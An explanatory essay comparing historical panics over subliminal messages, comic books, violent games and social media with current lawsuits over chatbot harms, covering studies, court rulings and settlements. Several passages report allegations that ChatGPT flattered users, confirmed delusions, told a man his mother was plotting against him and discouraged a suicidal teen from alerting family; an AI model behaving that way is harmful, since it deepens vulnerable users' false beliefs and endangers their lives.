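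Other people's tests failed to reproduce James Vicary's 1957 claim that subliminal messages made cinema audiences buy more popcorn and Coca-Cola. In 1958 Canadian television flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a programme, and viewers made no more calls than usual. When the broadcaster asked them to guess the message, almost half of those who wrote in said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about Vicary's claim. Vicary admitted in 1962 that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and he may never have run the experiment.

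Expectations also explained the apparent success of subliminal self-help tapes. In 1991 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave 237 people tapes that supposedly improved either memory or self-esteem, and swapped the labels on half of them. After a month neither tape had worked, but many people believed they had improved in whatever way the label promised. News coverage could affect people's accounts of chatbots in the same way.

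Subliminal words can have small effects. In a 2006 experiment by Johan Karremans and colleagues, thirsty people were more likely to choose a brand of iced tea after its name had been flashed without their noticing. But the difference between influencing someone's choice of drink and causing a suicide helped decide the best-known lawsuit over subliminal messages.

In December 1985 two young men in Nevada, Raymond Belknap and James Vance, made a suicide pact after hours of drinking and listening to the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Belknap died that day. Vance survived with severe injuries and died in 1988. Their families alleged that one of the band's songs contained the hidden words "do it". Judge Jerry Whitehead held that the First Amendment does not protect messages that listeners cannot consciously hear, so the families avoided the free-speech problem that defeated the suit over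 Ozzy Osbourne's songs.

The families still lost in a 1990 trial without a jury. Whitehead found that the words were audible but accidental, produced by the singer's breathing combining with a guitar. He also found no adequate scientific proof that such a message could lead anyone to suicide, and he thought the men's troubled lives offered other explanations. Failed replications had discredited Vicary's claim long before, so in this dispute the court and the scientists agreed.

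### Comic books

Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who ran a clinic in Harlem, believed that crime and horror comics were making children delinquent. His book *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) described many young patients who read them, and he repeated his case to a Senate subcommittee that spring. But nearly all American children read comics, so nearly all delinquents did too. The sociologist Frederic Thrasher had objected in 1949 that Wertham described no proper comparison group. More than a billion people now use AI, so lists of troubled chatbot users have the same weakness.

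Comic book publishers had good legal protection, since in *Winters v. New York* (1948) the US Supreme Court had struck down a state law against magazines filled with stories of bloodshed and crime. But parents, shops and politicians were turning against them, so in 1954 they adopted a code that banned vampires, kept the words "horror" and "terror" out of titles, and required good to defeat evil. Many distributors would not carry a comic without the code's seal, and the publisher EC soon dropped its horror titles. By 1959, when the Supreme Court of California struck down Los Angeles County's ban on selling crime comics to children, the code had already removed most of those comics from the market.

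Self-regulation ended the political fight, and television replaced comics as the main worry about children. Nobody checked Wertham's evidence thoroughly until the Library of Congress opened his papers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who studies libraries and young readers, compared his notes with his book and reported in 2012 that he had changed patients' ages, altered quotations and left out other likely causes of their problems. In a passage on Batman's supposed sexual influence on boys, he had merged two patients into one and omitted that they preferred other heroes.

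Tilley's discovery shows that Wertham had not proved comics were harmful, but it leaves open whether they were. It came 58 years after the Comics Code, too late to help the artists and writers who had lost their work. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases also select excerpts from long records, but defendants can demand the full chat log during the case, so it should not take decades to find a misleading excerpt.

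### Violent video games

Researchers studied violent video games far more carefully than Wertham had studied comics. In 2010 the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues combined studies of more than 130,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.2 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in aggression. But many of the experiments measured mild acts in a laboratory, such as how loudly players chose to blast an opponent with noise. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues re-examined the same studies in 2017 and concluded that a bias towards publishing positive results had exaggerated the experimental effects.

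Better studies have not produced full agreement. In 2018, Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time, and found a small link between violent games and later physical aggression. The next year, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link among 1,004 British teenagers, using official ratings of the games' violence and carers' reports of the teenagers' behaviour. Neither result comes close to showing that games cause massacres, which the public feared after the 1999 Columbine school shooting.

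The legal dispute over violent video games ended in 2011, when the US Supreme Court voted seven to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* to strike down a California law against selling them to children. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that games are speech, so California had to show that they directly caused harm, but the state relied mainly on correlations. Scalia noted that Craig Anderson, a psychologist whose research the state cited, had found similar effects from watching Bugs Bunny cartoons, which the state had no plans to restrict.

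The standard of proof mattered because uncertainty counts against the government when a law restricts speech for its content. California could therefore have lost even if violent games did make some children more aggressive. Lawsuits by victims' families also failed. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims against game makers and other companies over a Kentucky school shooting, partly because the companies could not have foreseen it. No cache of internal documents had emerged to suggest that they could have. The industry had also rated its own games since 1994, which gave parents some control and politicians less reason to try to restrict games again.

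### The social media trials

Lawyers suing social media companies have tried to avoid the speech problem by blaming features the companies designed, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and constant notifications, rather than the posts users write. After Judge Carolyn Kuhl's 2023 ruling, the coordinated suits in Los Angeles went ahead as negligence claims, not product liability claims.

In the first bellwether, or test case, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026 a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and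 Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that Meta's share is 70%, or $4.2 million.

The companies had argued that their platforms are safe for most young users, according to Scientific American. That may well be true, but it doesn't rebut a claim that the platforms harmed a particular user. Kuhl refused to order a new trial, and both companies are appealing. The verdict is encouraging for the families suing OpenAI because Kaley won without persuading the court that an app is a product. It helps less with their complaints about what a chatbot said, because Kaley's lawyers had focused on features that would exist regardless of what other users posted.

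No second verdict has followed in Los Angeles. The next plaintiff, a minor from Florida, dropped similar claims against Meta in July. Lawyers interviewed for Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* thought the early results showed more about tactics than about the thousands of pending cases.

A trial over alleged harm to two teenage girls was due to begin in late October. Meta replied that one of them had used TikTok far more than Instagram and that her personal circumstances had contributed to her problems, according to ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026). Before the trials, the parties also disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Chatbot companies will raise similar alternative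 causes. But Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

State officials have won much larger sums by accusing Meta of deception. The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about safety and failed to protect young users from predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In August Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for a total of up to $17 billion over ten years. If the court approves, Meta must accept an independent auditor, block overnight use by minors, and set a default limit of two hours a day, among other changes, according to the California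 Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Adam's Law sets the same daily limit for chatbots.

Meta's $17 billion settlement with states ended a federal trial in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits and making a matching payment. Even the full sum averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The company had calculated that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, so it had reason to settle whether or not its apps had made anyone ill. It admitted no wrongdoing. *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026) cites legal observers who say the deal leaves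 individual plaintiffs free to continue their suits.

### What Meta's documents revealed

Internal documents distinguish the social media dispute from the three older ones. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published Meta's own research on Instagram. According to one slide, the app made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies and were judging the app's effect on themselves, so it is weak evidence that Instagram caused the harm, but much better evidence that Meta had been told of a possible danger.

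Court filings unsealed in 2025 described a more informative experiment, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Plaintiffs allege that Meta suppressed the result. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed, and participants' expectations could indeed have affected what they reported. At the states' trial, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. In a statement quoted by News From The States, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., claimed that the research "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", which is more than the research shows.

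### Why school districts lost in California

More than a thousand school districts are also suing to recover what they spent on students' mental health and behaviour. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive the claims of four districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island. According to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, the court agreed with Kuhl's 2024 ruling that they could not sue for negligence or nuisance.

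The obstacle was that the districts' expenses arose from harm to their students rather than to the districts themselves. *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that at the August hearing the judges questioned whether negligence law lets a district recover such expenses. A court can reject such a claim while assuming that social media did injure the students, so the ruling does not contradict Kaley's verdict and is not evidence that the apps are safe. A district that had to hire counsellors because of chatbots would face the same obstacle in California's courts.

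Federal courts have been more receptive. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let districts' negligence claims go forward in narrowed form four months after Kuhl rejected them. The first federal test case, brought by a small district in Kentucky, settled in May 2026, weeks before trial. It was one of about 1,200 similar cases, according to Fortune (2026), and the settlement covers only that district. In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, the law professor Goldman (2024) argued that districts were blaming social media for problems with many overlapping causes. That objection is fair when a district claims its total costs, because separating the causes is even harder for thousands of students than for one.

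The design theory has not removed the older defences. In August a federal appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not spare a company from being sued, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The companies therefore could not avoid trial through an early appeal, but they can still raise the defence later. In November New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of claims blaming social media companies for a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, according to WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026).

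### Small averages and large verdicts

Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms young people. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis had lumped social media together with television, and boys together with girls. They found a considerably stronger link when they looked only at girls' social media use.

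Those figures are all correlations. In 2022, Luca Braghieri and colleagues came closer to measuring cause by comparing American colleges that Facebook reached at different times. Students' mental health worsened by a small amount on average, about 0.085 standard deviations, after Facebook arrived. The Facebook of 2005 was, however, a very different product from today's Instagram. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

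The estimated effects of violent games were, if anything, larger than those of social media. Anderson's correlation corresponds to about ten times as much variation as Orben and Przybylski's upper figure, although the studies measured different outcomes and neither figure proves causation. Yet game makers won in court, while Meta has paid or promised billions of dollars. The outcomes differed mostly because of the companies' own features and records and the legal claims that plaintiffs chose.

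### Where chatbots fall on the five points

| | Subliminal messages | Comic books | Violent games | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Shown only for trivial choices | Assumed | Small and disputed | Plausible; strength disputed | Shown for false beliefs, not for new illness |
| Evidence of harm | None reliable | Anecdotes, some falsified | Many studies with weak measures | Large studies, small averages | Logs, case reports and short trials |
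| Maker's control | Full, but the alleged message was an accident | Full | Full | Over features, not users' posts | Over training and safeguards, less over each reply |
| Documents showing knowledge | None | None known | None known | Many | OpenAI's public admissions; few internal records |
| Protection as speech | Denied in Nevada | Strong | Strong | Weaker for design features | Undecided |
| What ended the dispute | Failed replication, then a judgment | Self-regulation, then loss of interest | A Supreme Court ruling | Continuing, with verdicts and settlements | Continuing |

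Chatbots most resemble social media, but the evidence about them differs. There is more direct evidence of how chatbots could harm users, because a log can show a chatbot confirming a delusion, whereas no comparable record can show Instagram persuading a girl that she was ugly. There is much less evidence of harm across a population. Most chatbot trials lasted a month or less, while researchers have followed social media users for many years.

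OpenAI clearly controls which version of ChatGPT people use. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, whereas a comics publisher could not have taken back copies that children already had. The company's control over individual replies is less clear, because nobody there chose the sentences that ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine. Internal company documents could affect the chatbot cases most. If discovery reveals that staff measured psychological harm and kept it secret, the cases will look much more like those against Meta. A jury may be far more sympathetic if staff promptly and honestly tried to fix a newly discovered problem.

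### The case for calling it a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term "moral panic", meaning a reaction out of proportion to the threat, in a 1972 study of the British public's alarm over two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Much of the reaction to chatbots fits this description. A few terrible stories receive heavy coverage, the accused product is new and popular with the young, and politicians vote almost unanimously to restrict it. Psychosis and suicide existed long before chatbots, and no published statistics show that chatbots have increased either.

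The history also gives some reason to be suspicious of experts who are certain. Wertham was a respected psychiatrist who had treated children and sincerely wanted to protect them. Many people now warning about chatbots have similar qualifications and evidence. Restrictions can also do harm, as they did to comics artists, and some people value their conversations with chatbots.

But the term "moral panic" describes the public's reaction, and the public can overreact to a real danger. Cohen pointed out that the label does not mean nothing happened. Some old fears about media have also proved partly justified. In the eighteenth century, several places banned Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* because people believed it inspired suicides. It is uncertain whether it did, but researchers have since found that suicides rise after news of a celebrity's suicide, which suggests that the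 general fear was reasonable.

The moral-panic argument works well against the claim that chatbots are causing an epidemic of psychological harm, which lacks adequate evidence. It has little force against a particular family's suit, because Fredric Wertham's errors about comic books have no bearing on whether ChatGPT discouraged Adam Raine from leaving a sign for his family to find.

### Whether a conversation differs in kind

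The main reason to think the older disputes are a poor guide is that a comic book is the same for every reader, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person. It responds to what that person has just written, and can keep doing so for months. The Adams estate alleges that ChatGPT told a frightened man that his own mother was plotting against him. No publisher could have printed that story for him, and an editor would have had a chance to stop it.

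Opponents of video games similarly argued that games were more dangerous than books because the player takes part. Scalia answered that interactive stories were nothing new, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure books also decide what happens next. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the California law was invalid, but he warned against assuming that a new technology is essentially the same as an older one. His caution applies better to chatbots than to the games of 2011, because designers had planned most of what a player could encounter in those games, while a chatbot's developers cannot list its possible replies in advance.

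Experiments have not yet shown how much this difference matters. Tailoring replies to the user barely helped in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion, but adaptation may matter more when a chatbot agrees with a belief the user already holds. A direct test would randomly give people either a chatbot's adaptive replies or a fixed text with the same claims, then compare how firmly each group believed those claims. Researchers could do this safely with harmless false beliefs.

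Because chatbots adapt to their users, they can also help prevent harm. Unlike a record or a comic, a chatbot can detect that a user is suicidal and suggest that a child talk to a teacher, and ChatGPT often does both. Chatbots could therefore help some vulnerable people more than any earlier medium, and harm others more.
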